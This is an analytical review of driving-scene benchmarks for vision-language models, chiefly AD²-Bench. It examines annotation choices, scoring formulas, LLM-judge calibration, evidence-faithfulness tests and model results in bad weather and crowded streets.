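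The models scored higher on dimensions where people agreed more. Some of this is unavoidable, because no model can reliably match a label that would change with a different annotator. Reporting human agreement beside each score therefore helps readers judge whether a low score is due to the model or the labels. People agreed well about economic activities, for example, but the models scored only moderately, which suggests that they missed something visible. A low score on a dimension where people also disagree is much weaker evidence of a fault in the model.

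Refusals are harder to compare between people and models. For overall impression, people could choose "Cannot judge" or "Not applicable", and several models chose "Not applicable" more often than people did. But the prompt told the models to use that label whenever the evidence was unclear, so the difference may come from the instructions.

A model's score also depends on how the tester counts "Not applicable". Suppose most people choose "Not applicable" for 40 of 100 images, and a model chooses it for those 40 and for 40 others, then gets 15 of the remaining 20 right. If the tester counts "Not applicable" as an ordinary label, the model scores 55%. If the tester leaves out the 40 images on which people abstained, as Mushkani did, the model scores 15 out of 60, or 25%. Publishing the abstention rates would explain the gap.

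Mushkani argues against limiting tests to what is visible and leaving out matters of opinion, such as comfort and safety, because cities will ask models about these anyway and would otherwise have no evidence of how the answers relate to people's views. Another objection is that results would be impossible to compare if communities could revise the categories. The proposed remedy is to number each version of the test and document what changed.

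The study is too small to settle what Montrealers think, with 230 completed forms for 100 images. Its consensus rules also hide some disagreement. If an image has two annotators and they choose different labels, a single-choice question is excluded as a tie. If the question allows several labels, every label either annotator chose counts as consensus, because the threshold is half of the annotators. Publishing the individual judgments, as Mushkani recommends where feasible, would show the disagreement in both cases.

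Bad weather could add to this kind of disagreement. If people differ over whether a foggy square looks safe, the fog may be hiding what they need to see, or they may have different ideas of safety. Asking the same people about a clear photograph of the same place would help distinguish the two, but the Montreal study did not include such pairs.

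## How a benchmark with annotated evidence is built

To check how a model reached its answer, a test needs reference answers for the intermediate steps, and someone has to write them. AD²-Bench has about 10,000 images and 70,000 question-answer pairs. For 5,406 of the images, its annotators also wrote a series of answers that starts with the weather and ends with a driving decision.

*AD2-Bench* (Wei, Qiang and colleagues, June 2025) first presented the benchmark as a driving test in Chinese and English. Wei and colleagues described it again in August 2026, this time as a test of reasoning in complex urban scenes, and gave more detail about how they had built it.

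| | June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the steps | Chain of thought | Chain of evidence |
| Images with a full chain | 5,406 in most places, 5,046 in one | 5,406 |
| Automatic filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no threshold given | Gemini 2.5 Pro, complexity score above 6 |
| Wrong options | Text from the image, or wording close to the right answer | Lookalike objects, and objects that are common in such scenes but absent |
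| Agreement between annotators | Not reported | Fleiss' kappa of 0.75 to 0.92 |

The questions seem to have changed little. The same 12 open models appear in both papers, and their scores on basic perception and relations differ only by rounding, so either the questions stayed the same or the researchers reused the old scores. The new entries in the table therefore probably describe the original work more fully, and details from 2025 probably still apply.

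### Choosing the photographs

The researchers took real photographs from existing road image collections and the web, and sorted them into seven categories: rain, snow, fog, sandstorm, night, dawn and overcast. In most categories the main difficulty is the weather or darkness, but the daytime and dawn photographs mostly show dense traffic or complicated road layouts. A photograph of a rainy night fits two categories, so a low score on night photographs may partly reflect rain.

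Where a collection had weather labels, the researchers used them to find suitable images, which experts then checked. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each unlabelled image from 0 to 10 for complexity, based on how many objects it contained and how clear it was. Experts reviewed only those that scored above 6 and rejected any with unrecognisable content or too low a resolution.

The score saves people from looking through thousands of images of quiet streets, but Gemini can only count the objects it detects. If it misses a pedestrian in dark clothes on an otherwise empty, dark road, the image scores low and no expert looks at it. The filter may therefore remove some of the images on which models fail most badly. Experts could estimate how often this happens by checking a random sample of the rejected images, but neither paper reports such a check.

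The expert audit ensures that a person can answer every question, so a wrong answer is more likely to be due to the model. But it also removes the images on which a model should abstain, so the benchmark doesn't penalize a model for always answering. The rejected images, which the experts have already identified, could form a second test in which "cannot determine" is the correct answer.

To build ObsDriveBench, Yan and colleagues took about 1,300 test frames from K-Radar, a set of driving recordings, and wrote more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions about them. Some questions are about whether the camera can observe an object at all, so images in which poor visibility hides the object are useful to the test.

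AD²-Bench blurs every face but leaves licence plates readable for questions about text. Blurring protects privacy, but it can hide whether a nearby pedestrian is looking towards the car, which is useful evidence about what the pedestrian will do next.

### Splitting a decision into questions

Each annotation is a record with six fields:

$$P_i = (Q_i, C_i, I_i, L_i, B_i, A_i).$$

Each benchmark entry contains the question, the number of its sub-task (1 to 33), the image, the prompt type, the coordinates and the reference answer. In one printed example, the question is what text appears inside a red rectangle. The prompt type is a box, the coordinates define a rectangle about 90 pixels wide and 38 high, and the answer is the eight characters inside it.

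In that record, the coordinates show exactly where the evidence is, but Wei and colleagues defined this field in 2025 as the coordinates of the prompt, the place the question points to. The record has no separate field for the region that supports an answer. For a question such as "which other vehicles will affect the car?", the reference can be just a sentence about a black sedan making a U-turn in the distance. A model that misread a different car and wrote the same sentence would match it.

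The annotators write a chain by starting with the decision and splitting it into smaller questions. They arrange these in a directed acyclic graph, where arrows run from each question to the ones that need its answer and never form a loop. Some questions are about what is visible, such as whether a truck is turning, and others are about what that implies, such as whether the truck will cross the car's path. Specialists in perception check the coordinates, and specialists in logic check that each answer follows from the evidence. The work took four batches, each with five experts and a separate lead annotator.

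InternVL3's reply about the black sedan in the rain, printed in the 2025 paper, shows why the steps are useful. The model correctly recognised the rain, then stated that no vehicles were visible ahead. Yet it finally advised keeping a safe distance from a white car, watching a black car further ahead and looking out for a pedestrian crossing the street. It had mentioned none of these in its answers about vehicles and pedestrians. It also sensibly advised slowing down on the wet road, so a test that scored only the decision could have missed the contradiction.

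### Four levels and 33 sub-tasks

The questions fall into four levels, each with its own checks.

| Level | What the questions cover | How experts checked the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic perception | Whether an object is present, how many there are and where | At least three experts cross-checked them |
| Advanced perception | Colour, clothing, vehicle lights, text, lane layout | Twenty experts answered independently, followed by two rounds of checks |
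| Relations | Position, social links, causes, occlusion | Experts annotated each type separately and checked one another's work |
| Reasoning and decision | Risks, other people's intentions, what to do | Built from checked perception and relation answers |

A relation question might ask whether an adult and a child belong together, or which car is hiding a cyclist. At the top level, some questions are about the effects of weather or darkness, and others about a marked area such as an accident site. An occlusion question asks where a partly hidden person is heading. A cross-role question asks the model to take another road user's point of view and predict what that person intends.

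Wei and colleagues used cluster analysis, which groups similar items, to divide the levels into 33 sub-tasks, with 12 for perception, 10 for relations and 11 for reasoning and decisions. The perception tasks include existence checks, two kinds of counting and locating eight classes of object. If each class is a separate task, these make up at least 11 of the 12, so it is unclear where reading text or describing lanes fits.

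Some categories also seem very small. For ten of the 12 models tested in 2025, the score on social relations matches a whole number of correct answers out of 95. The scores on causal relations fit a total of 131 equally well. Either these categories are a tiny part of the 70,000 questions, or the researchers tested the models on a sample. With 95 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, so small differences between models on social relations could be due to chance.

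### One foggy street from weather to decision

The 2025 paper includes a worked chain for a foggy two-way street:

1. **Weather and road.** Fog greatly reduces visibility. On the right, a dashed yellow line marks a lane for non-motorised traffic.
2. **Key vehicles.** A silver-grey sedan directly ahead is signalling left. It partly hides an orange box truck that was approaching and now appears to be turning across the road. A white car in the next lane is coming towards the camera at a safe distance.
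3. **Pedestrians and cyclists.** A person with a white dog is on the far-left pavement and poses little immediate risk.
4. **Traffic rules.** The model must report any traffic lights, signs, lane lines and road markings. The worked example has no separate answer for this step, although the first answer already covers the lane marking.
5. **Decision.** The car should slow down considerably and prepare to stop.

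The truck is the hardest part of this scene because fog and the sedan both obscure it. A model that missed it would fail the second step but could still reach the right decision based on the fog alone.

The other examples have the same problem, since all three reference decisions printed in the 2025 paper are to reduce speed. A better test of whether the decision depends on the evidence would pair this street with an equally foggy one where no truck is turning. If the correct decision were "stop" with the truck and "continue slowly" without it, a model could not get both right from the fog alone.

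The researchers ask the five questions either in a single prompt or one at a time, with earlier answers included in later prompts. If those earlier answers come from the model, a truck it misses in step 2 is also missing from the text it uses to decide. Supplying the reference answers instead would show whether the model can make a good decision once it has the right evidence.

The final decision is also only text that no car acts on. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in automated driving, lists AD²-Bench as a test of reasoning quality. It finds that no benchmark jointly covers reasoning, grounding, whether the planned path follows from the reasoning, and safety when the system's actions affect what happens next.

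### Pointing to the evidence

Many AD²-Bench questions come with a hint about where to look, which the researchers call a vision prompt. They found that models handled written coordinates poorly, so they drew the marks on the image:

- **Region prompts** are boxes around an area with several relevant objects. One surrounds an accident with two police officers and a crashed car, and the model must work out how the scene affects the road ahead.
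- **Point prompts** mark a visible part of a mostly hidden object. One marks a pedestrian in white who is walking towards the camera behind a braking car.
- **Text prompts** identify an object in words, such as "the second black off-road vehicle" at the front left. The model then describes where two pedestrians are relative to it.

Other questions use the image alone, so testers can compare a model's answers with and without a mark.

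A point avoids the clutter of overlapping boxes, but it can hide some of what it marks. Before it is scaled to the image, the standard marker has a radius of 3 pixels and covers about 28 pixels. If only an 8-by-8-pixel patch is visible, a marker of that size covers more than 40% of it.

The black sedan in the rain also shows that a model can still answer wrongly after a hint. Wei and colleagues marked the car and report that Qwen2.5-VL then gave the right colour and direction of travel. But the reply they print describes a dark motorcycle moving forward in the same direction as the camera car, so only the colour was right.

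A red dot also hints that an object matters, so marking harmless parked cars in some questions would show whether models treat any marked object as a hazard.

### Wrong options and "target absent"

For most questions about attributes and relations, the model chooses from options A to F. The first four are the correct answer and three distractors, wrong answers designed to be tempting. Wei and colleagues describe two kinds of distractor. One names something that looks similar, such as a bus when fog obscures a truck. The other names something that is common in such scenes but absent from this one, which tests whether the model relies on the image or on what such scenes usually contain.

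According to the 2025 description, every question has its correct answer among the first four options. If so, option E ("none of the above") and option F ("target absent") are never correct. A model that chooses F because it can't see the object would always score zero, less than the 25% it could expect from guessing among the first four. This conflicts with the researchers' argument that E and F, which they call abstention options, penalise unfounded confidence.

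Wei and colleagues suggest that some models did poorly on occlusion because they often chose E or F when they could not make out an object, while older models that guessed more often did better.

The wording adds to the problem. One printed question, about a cyclist's movement, lists all six options but tells the model to reply only with A, B, C or D. Its option F begins "You don't have an answer", which is closer to "cannot determine" than to "target absent". Separate options for these two meanings, each correct on a known share of questions, would allow proper scoring of abstention.

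### Models that check the labels

After the experts wrote their first answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5-Max scored them against the images. Any expert label that differed from the models' consensus went to review. This catches slips with little effort, but it can also push the labels towards the models' mistakes.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 labels are wrong. The models disagree with 300 of these, and also with 1,900 of the 9,500 correct labels. The experts review all 2,200. They fix the 300 errors, but wrongly change 95 correct labels to the models' answers. The number of errors falls from 500 to 295, but every remaining error matches the models' consensus, and a model that answered every question correctly would lose about 3 points.

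GPT-4o was both a checker and one of the models tested in 2026, and other Gemini and Qwen models were also tested. Publishing the labels from before and after review would let others measure whether these models gained an advantage.

In 2025, Wei and colleagues also used Gemini to polish the answers about advanced perception, turn them into multiple-choice questions and combine the annotations about relations. They describe the chains as purely manual, but they built them by refining these perception and relation annotations. They hoped to cut costs by having models do more of the annotation in future, which would make independent checks more important.

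### How far the annotators agreed

Before the main work, candidate annotators labelled 50 difficult images that already had reference answers. Wei and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of annotator pairs that agree, averaged over the images. $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, calculated by squaring each label's overall share and adding the results. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

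The table also shows how many of the 50 annotations were identical to the reference.

| Subject | Identical to reference | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| People | 39 | 0.75 |
| Vehicles | 36 | 0.78 |
| Traffic signs | 42 | 0.83 |
| Final decision, at first | 41 | 0.86 |
| Final decision, after calibration | 44 | 0.92 |

These values are high, but they come from a qualification exercise and don't measure how consistent the 70,000 finished answers are. The rise from 0.86 to 0.92 also came with only three more annotations identical to the reference. If the annotators labelled the same images again after discussing them, some improvement would be unsurprising.

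Wei and colleagues write that the annotators initially disagreed on the final decision, but less than they did on people, vehicles or signs. Annotators can choose the same action, such as slowing down, even when they report seeing different things.

To raise agreement further, the researchers told annotators to prioritise safety whenever the visual evidence was ambiguous. Suppose two annotators judge 50 images. Both choose "slow down" for 30 and "continue" for 10. They disagree on the other 10, each choosing "slow down" for five. Their raw agreement is 80%, chance agreement is 58% and kappa is 0.52. If the rule makes both choose "slow down" for the disputed images, kappa rises to 1, even though the visual evidence is the same. A program that always answered "slow down" would then match 80% of the labels.

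The rule is reasonable advice for a driver, and it gives the test one answer per image. But it hides which decisions were ambiguous and makes the usual answer even more common. Publishing the annotators' original choices, as Mushkani recommends for urban tests, would let testers report separate scores for the clear and disputed images.

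## How answers and their evidence are scored

An answer in AD²-Bench can be a letter, a point, a box, the text on a sign, or a chain of written steps. Each kind of answer has its own measure, and some measures give much more credit than others for nearly correct answers. Wei and colleagues average the results, so a lenient measure can raise a model's overall score.

### Letters, points, boxes and signs

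Multiple-choice and yes/no questions use plain accuracy. For questions about where something is, the model gives a point. If the point lies $d$ pixels from the reference, it earns

$$\text{acc} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.005\,d}.$$

| Distance from the reference | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 1.00 |
| 20 pixels | 0.91 |
| 100 pixels | 0.67 |
| 200 pixels | 0.50 |
| 500 pixels | 0.29 |

The scoring is generous, giving half credit to a point 200 pixels from its target. If the target is a car 40 pixels wide, that point misses by five car widths and probably lands on something else. In an image of 1,600 by 900 pixels, a program that always pointed at the centre would score about 0.32 if the targets were spread evenly. It would score higher on distant traffic, which tends to appear near the middle. The score also depends on image size, because halving the image's width and height turns a 200-pixel miss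 into a 100-pixel one.

A box's score is its IoU, which is much stricter on small objects. In the earlier example, a box 10 pixels too far right and 5 too low around a small car had an IoU of 0.39. The centre of that box is 11 pixels off, so a point with the same error would score 0.95. Reporting the share of points that land on the right object would also be useful.

For text on signs and licence plates, the character error rate (CER) counts the edits that separate the model's text from the reference:

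$$\text{CER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted characters, and $N$ is the length of the reference. A lower rate is better. A model that reads "SPEED LIMIT 35" as "SPEED LIMIT 85" makes one error in 14 characters, a CER of only 7%, even though it gets the speed limit wrong. The rate can exceed 100%. If a sign reads "STOP" and the model replies "The sign says STOP", the 14 extra characters give a CER of 350%.

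Wei and colleagues leave CER out of the overall average and use a character-level F1 score instead. It combines precision $P$, the share of the model's characters that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of the reference characters that the model found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If the calculation ignores character order, reading 35 as 53 gets a perfect F1 score. Any reply longer than 50 words counts as wrong, because some models, especially the LLaVA series, wrote long descriptions instead of the text on the sign.

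### Four scores for a chain of evidence

A chain has steps $A_1, \dots, A_N$, ending with the decision, and the annotators' reference has matching steps $G_1, \dots, G_N$. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, is the LLM judge. It rates each item from 1 to 10, and the researchers rescale the rating to a 0–1 scale. In the formulas below, $J$ is the rescaled rating, and its subscript shows which quality is rated.

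The hallucination resistance score (HRS) is the average factual accuracy of the steps:

$$\text{HRS} = \frac{J_{\text{fact}}(A_1, G_1) + \dots + J_{\text{fact}}(A_N, G_N)}{N}.$$

The logical reliability score (LRS) rates whether each step follows from the one before, on the assumption that the earlier step is true:

$$\text{LRS} = \frac{J_{\text{logic}}(A_1, A_2) + \dots + J_{\text{logic}}(A_{N-1}, A_N)}{N-1}.$$

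The self-consistency score (SCS) rates the whole chain for contradictions:

$$\text{SCS} = J_{\text{consistency}}(A_1, \dots, A_N).$$

The explainability alignment score (EAS) rates how well the earlier steps support the decision:

$$\text{EAS} = J_{\text{support}}(A_1, \dots, A_{N-1};\, A_N).$$

Suppose a model hallucinates a tram in the rainy U-turn photograph and reasons sensibly from there.

| Step | Model's chain | Reference |
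|---|---|---|
| 1 | A tram is ahead on the left | A distant car is making a U-turn |
| 2 | It may stop, and passengers may step into the road | The car may cross the camera car's path |
| 3 | Slow down | Slow down |

A strict judge might rate the accuracy of the three steps at 0, 0 and 1, for an HRS of 0.33. The other three scores would be close to 1, because the chain is logical, consistent and leads naturally to the decision. Scoring these qualities separately helps trace the error to what the model saw rather than how it reasoned.

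The four scores overlap, although Wei and colleagues call them orthogonal. A decision that contradicts the earlier steps lowers LRS, SCS and EAS together. InternVL3's reply about the black sedan would probably lose points on all three, because its warning about a white car contradicts its earlier finding of no vehicles.

Omissions are a bigger gap, because HRS, as defined, rates only whether the things a step mentions are real. A chain that reads "the road is wet, wet roads lengthen braking distances, slow down" could score well on all four measures without mentioning the turning car. Yet leaving out that car was the most common error in the printed replies to this photograph. The 2025 version of the benchmark handled omissions better because its step score had the judge rate coverage of the key points in the reference as well as correctness.

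Averaging also makes a single false step look minor. With five steps, one complete fabrication lowers HRS only to 0.8, even if the decision depends on it. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) uses a stricter rule, in which a judge checks every sentence that describes the image and labels the whole chain unfaithful if any of them gets a relevant detail wrong. The judge also identifies the first such sentence.

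Other measures penalise additions rather than omissions. *Reason2Drive* (2023), an earlier driving test, aligns a model's steps with the reference steps and penalises any that the solution does not need. This discourages padding, but it can penalise a true and useful observation that the annotators left out.

None of the four AD²-Bench formulas compares coordinates, which the benchmark tests in separate questions.

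### Combining the chain with the decision

For reasoning questions answered with a chain, Wei and colleagues publish one number:

$$\text{score} = 0.4 \times \text{process} + 0.6 \times \text{decision}.$$

They describe this as a strict rule that penalises correct answers reached through hallucinated reasoning. The table shows how the rule works when the decision is scored as either right or wrong.

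| Process score | Decision | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | right | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | right | 0.64 |
| 0 | right | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | wrong | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | wrong | 0.04 |

A right decision with almost no valid evidence loses 0.36 points, but any right decision scores higher than any wrong one, regardless of their evidence chains. "Slow down" is the reference decision in every worked example from 2025, and a model that always gave this answer would earn at least 0.6 on such questions.

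The same problem affects comparisons between models. A model that gets 80% of its decisions right with an average process score of 0.1 scores 0.52 overall, while one that gets 50% right with an average process score of 0.5 scores only 0.50, even though its evidence is far better.

Wei and colleagues do not explain how they calculate the process score from the four chain scores. The tram chain scores well under either of two possible methods, even though the tram does not exist. If the process score is the plain average of the four, it is 0.83 and the combined score is 0.93. If the process score is HRS alone, the combined score is 0.73.

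They also don't report the four scores separately for any model, which makes it much harder to diagnose where a model fails. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's combined score of 52.3% could mean 87% correct decisions with chains that score zero, or 21% correct decisions with perfect chains.

The chain has even less influence on the overall ranking. The published overall scores match the plain average of the benchmark's four levels, and the combined score is the only score in the top level. The process score therefore counts for 10% of a model's overall result.

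A better measure for the stated aim would be the share of questions on which a model makes the right decision and gives no false evidence for it. Publishing this share next to decision accuracy would show how many right decisions come with false evidence.

### How far to trust the judge

Wei and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a judge and compared its scores with those of trained human experts for answers from three models. They tested four versions of the judge's prompt. The first gave only brief definitions of the scores. The second added a detailed rubric that required lower scores for right answers reached by wrong reasoning. The third added difficult examples with the experts' scores and explanations, and the fourth doubled the number of examples.

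| Model | Experts | Definitions | Rubric | Examples | More examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 53.0 | 61.1 | 56.2 | 53.5 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.3 | 60.8 | 55.6 | 52.7 | 52.7 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 51.2 | 58.5 | 54.4 | 51.8 | 50.7 |

With only definitions in the prompt, the judge's scores were about 8 points higher than the experts'. With worked examples, the gap shrank to 0.5 points, and the researchers adopted that version because the fourth one cost twice as much for little gain. A judge given only definitions can therefore inflate scores by more than the difference between many models.

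But the comparison covers only average scores. If experts rate four chains 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a judge rates the same chains 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, both averages are 0.5 even though the judge ranks the chains in reverse order. The three models' scores are also within 2 points of one another, so a judge that gave every model 52 would look well calibrated. Agreement on individual chains, measured separately for each of the four scores, would be much stronger evidence.

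For these three models, the scores in the main results table (53.0, 52.3 and 51.2) are identical to the experts' scores, not the judge's scores under the adopted prompt. Wei and colleagues do not explain this, although they describe GPT-5.2 as the evaluator.

GPT-5.2's similarity ratings also serve as a training reward for the researchers' own model. That model may have learned to write descriptions that GPT-5.2 rates highly, and the comparison with experts did not include the model. Scores from human experts or an unrelated judge would show whether its advantage holds.

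Some judges work without the image. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026) reproduces the judging prompt for DriveLMM-o1, another test of driving answers. GPT-4o mini receives the question, the reference answer and the model's response as text, then rates the response from 1 to 10 on criteria such as traffic rules, common sense and hallucination. Without the image, it can detect a hallucination only as a mismatch with the reference. If a model reports a real cyclist whom the reference leaves out, the judge cannot verify that the cyclist exists.

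### Checking claims against records

A program can replace the judge if it has a full record of the scene. In *CityOS*, Kulshrestha, Globocnik and Mittal present such a system, GroundingEval, which turns data from the CARLA driving simulator or from sensors in a room into a structured list of facts. A fixed function then compares each of a model's claims with the facts for the corresponding moment and returns one of five verdicts, including an abstention when the match is uncertain.

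The same claims always get the same verdicts, and the verdicts show whether an error concerns a count, a state, a relation or the timing of an event. In a simulated U-turn, for example, the record could contain the car's position and heading in every frame, so checking "a car ahead is turning" would need no judgment about wording. A second check compares each recorded scene with the intended scenario and discards scenes that do not match.

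The checker can grade only structured claims, so the claims in an ordinary paragraph must first be extracted. A simulator records objects that no camera could see, so Kulshrestha and colleagues require every question to be answerable from real sensor data. This rule matters even more in fog. They leave more varied weather to future work.

Real photographs have no such record. For them, the closest equivalent is a set of boxes that people have drawn around the evidence.

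### Scoring the boxes themselves

*Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces TreeBench, which scores both a model's answer to a question and the bounding boxes it gives as evidence. The researchers started with 1,000 photographs of crowded scenes. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each proposed three questions per image, and eight experts chose the best or wrote their own. The researchers then dropped every question that four strong models all answered correctly, which left 405 questions.

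About a third of the questions test perception, such as identifying an object's material or condition. The rest require a further step, such as working out what is to a person's left from that person's point of view. Every object relevant to a question has a reference box, and these objects fill 3% of the image on average. The photographs show general scenes, and the test was not designed to cover bad weather.

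The boxes are scored by mIoU, but a question can have several targets and a model can draw several boxes. Wang and colleagues define two versions of the overlap, which they use as a training reward. For $M$ reference boxes $b_k$ and $N$ predicted boxes $\hat b_i$,

$$R_{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\max_i \text{IoU}(\hat b_i, b_k), \qquad P_{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_k \text{IoU}(\hat b_i, b_k).$$

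The recall version $R_{\text{IoU}}$ measures how well the model covered the targets, and the precision version $P_{\text{IoU}}$ measures how well, on average, each box it drew matched a target. If a model draws ten boxes for one target, and one has an IoU of 0.8 while the other nine miss, recall is 0.8 but precision is only 0.08. When Wang and colleagues rewarded recall alone, their model learned to list as many boxes as it could.

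A high mIoU can be misleading. Wei and colleagues trained one version of their model with a recall reward, and it reached an mIoU of 77.9% on TreeBench while answering only 1.1% of the questions correctly. They attribute the high score to oversized boxes that covered the whole image. That cannot be the full explanation under ordinary IoU, because a box around the whole image would have an IoU of only about 3% with a typical TreeBench target. A long list of boxes, scored by the best match, would better explain the score.

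Among models trained normally, those that drew more accurate boxes also answered more accurately. The three that Wang and colleagues compared had mIoUs of 30.0%, 35.7% and 44.0%, and respective accuracies of 37.5%, 39.0% and 50.4%. Within the test, the link was close for perception questions and weaker for reasoning questions. This pattern does not show that better boxes led to better answers, because only three models were compared and the best had extra training on both boxes and answers.

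TreeBench also cannot score o3's bounding boxes, because OpenAI does not release the model's reasoning. Driving systems that reason in internal vectors are similarly hard to score, and *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* finds that researchers have barely tested them for grounding.

### Whether the evidence was used

A model can draw a perfect box around a turning car even when its answer was based on something else. To find out whether the evidence affected the answer, testers have to change the evidence and check whether the answer changes.

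Wang and colleagues masked all the target objects in TreeBench. In a separate test, they left the images intact and gave the models the reference boxes as text. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Normal | Targets masked | Boxes supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54.8 | 33.8 | 58.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.1 | 33.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-4o | 46.9 | 29.1 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.9 | 29.9 | 51.9 |
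| InternVL3-8B | 38.8 | 29.6 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.0 | 31.8 | 43.7 |

Always choosing option A would score 28.6%, so masking the targets removed most of what the models had gained from the images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score dropped only slightly, mainly because it was already close to that baseline. Supplying the boxes raised every model's score, but by much less than masking lowered the scores of the strongest models, so difficulty in finding the targets explains only some of the errors.

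These masks covered the regions that people had marked, whether or not the model had attended to them. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) instead masked the regions that its own model attended to most. Accuracy on V*, a test of small details in large images, fell from 83.8% to 36.5%. Masking the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7%. This control matters because any large grey patch can cause errors.

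*Peek-a-Boo Reasoning* (2025) also has the model generate its reasoning again after the object is masked. If the new reasoning still describes the object in detail, the description must come from the surroundings or from a prior.

Masking shows that the answer depends on a region, but not that the written explanation reflects this. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tests the explanation directly. An image editor removes one object and fills in the background. The test then compares the model's probabilities for the answer options before ($p_k$) and after ($p'_k$):

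$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - p'_k|.$$

If removing the turning car lowers the probability of "brake" from 0.8 to 0.3 and raises "continue" from 0.2 to 0.7, the shift is 0.5, and an honest explanation should mention the car. The main score is the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the object, measured over many images. Listing every visible object doesn't raise a model's score, because the model then mentions objects equally often whether or not they affect its answer.

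The study also used a simpler score, which counts a failure only when the top answer changes and the explanation omits the object. This score can be high just because answers rarely change. If the answer changes in 50 of 1,000 pairs and the explanation never mentions the object, the score is still 95%.

The test covered eight open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-38B, and used about 5,300 pairs of everyday images. The models' explanations did not reliably identify what influenced their answers. Some left out an object whose removal changed the probabilities a lot, and others mentioned one that made little difference. Editing an image without removing anything caused smaller shifts, so editing artefacts do not account for the main effect. The pipeline produced a correct edit and a correct description of it in 88% of the 141 examples checked by hand.

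Explanations written after the answer matched the shifts better than reasoning written before it. This raises doubt about the assumption behind chains of evidence, that an answer will depend on the evidence given before it. However, the models in this test wrote free text without boxes, so a model trained to locate its evidence might behave differently.

A direct test of whether the written evidence affects the decision would edit the reasoning chain and leave the image unchanged. The tester could start with a chain that has the box correctly placed on the turning car, move the box to a parked car, change the description to match, and let the model finish. If the model still warns of a U-turn, the written evidence had little influence on the decision. None of these studies moves or swaps a cited box in this way, and none was designed around streets in bad weather.

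## What models score in bad weather and crowded streets

Wei and colleagues tested 23 existing models on AD²-Bench for their 2026 paper and ran Qwen3.5-9B in a separate experiment. The best of them scored 64 out of 100. The table shows eleven models' average scores on each of the benchmark's four levels, which count equally towards the overall score.

| Model | Overall | Basic perception | Advanced perception | Relations | Reasoning |
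|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes-7B | 63.8 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 53.0 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4 | 41.6 | 71.5 | 63.3 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60.7 | 63.7 | 67.2 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| InternVL3-78B | 60.2 | 45.4 | 74.1 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0 | 54.5 | 66.3 | 56.4 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.5 | 40.2 | 68.6 | 53.4 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.0 | 59.3 | 62.5 | 45.9 | 52.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 54.8 | 41.1 | 70.5 | 54.7 | 53.0 |
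| GPT-4o | 53.1 | 42.7 | 55.8 | 54.4 | 59.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.8 | 35.8 | 58.2 | 48.0 | 51.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 40.9 | 30.1 | 39.9 | 54.7 | 38.9 |

DeepEyes-7B is Qwen2.5-VL-7B further trained to zoom in on parts of an image while it reasons. It ranks above Gemini 3.5 Flash and open models ten times its size. GPT-4o only ties with MiniCPM-o 2.6, an 8-billion-parameter model for small devices.

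Some of these results probably reflect the test more than the models. LLaVA-1.5, from 2023, has the lowest score in the table on three levels, yet it matches Qwen2.5-VL-72B on relations. This is likely because the options "none of the above" and "target absent" never seem to be correct, which favours models that guess.

The same options may explain why GPT-4o scored 33% on questions about attributes such as clothing or vehicle lights, while LLaVA-1.5 scored 37% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 63%. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, GPT-4o abstained more readily than any other model. If it did so here too, it lost marks for caution. Data on how often each model chose the last two options would show whether this happened.

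### Boxes in the wrong units

The strangest result is in the detection task, where a model draws a box around an object and is scored on IoU (intersection over union), a measure of how closely its box matches the correct one. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 7 out of 100 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 51, even though Gemini did better on all three higher levels.

In the prompt they print, Wei and colleagues ask for the left, top, right and bottom edges of the box but don't give the unit. Qwen2.5-VL models output positions in pixels. Gemini models usually output them on a scale from 0 to 1,000, whatever the image size, with the vertical position first.

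Suppose a car in an image of 1,600 by 900 pixels spans pixels 800 to 840 across and 450 to 470 down. A perfect answer in Gemini's usual format is 500, 500, 522, 525. If the scoring program reads these numbers as pixels, it places the box 300 pixels too far left and 50 too low. The answer then scores zero because the box doesn't touch the car.

Two other results also suggest a problem with formats:

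- InternVL3's detection score stayed at about 6 as the model grew from 8 to 38 to 78 billion parameters, while its scores on the three higher levels rose.
- LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT both scored exactly 19.1 on the location task, which asks for a point. In an image of 1,600 by 900 pixels, a program that always pointed at the top-left corner would score between 18 and 20. A model that gives positions as fractions from 0 to 1 would seem to do just that if the scoring program read them as pixels.

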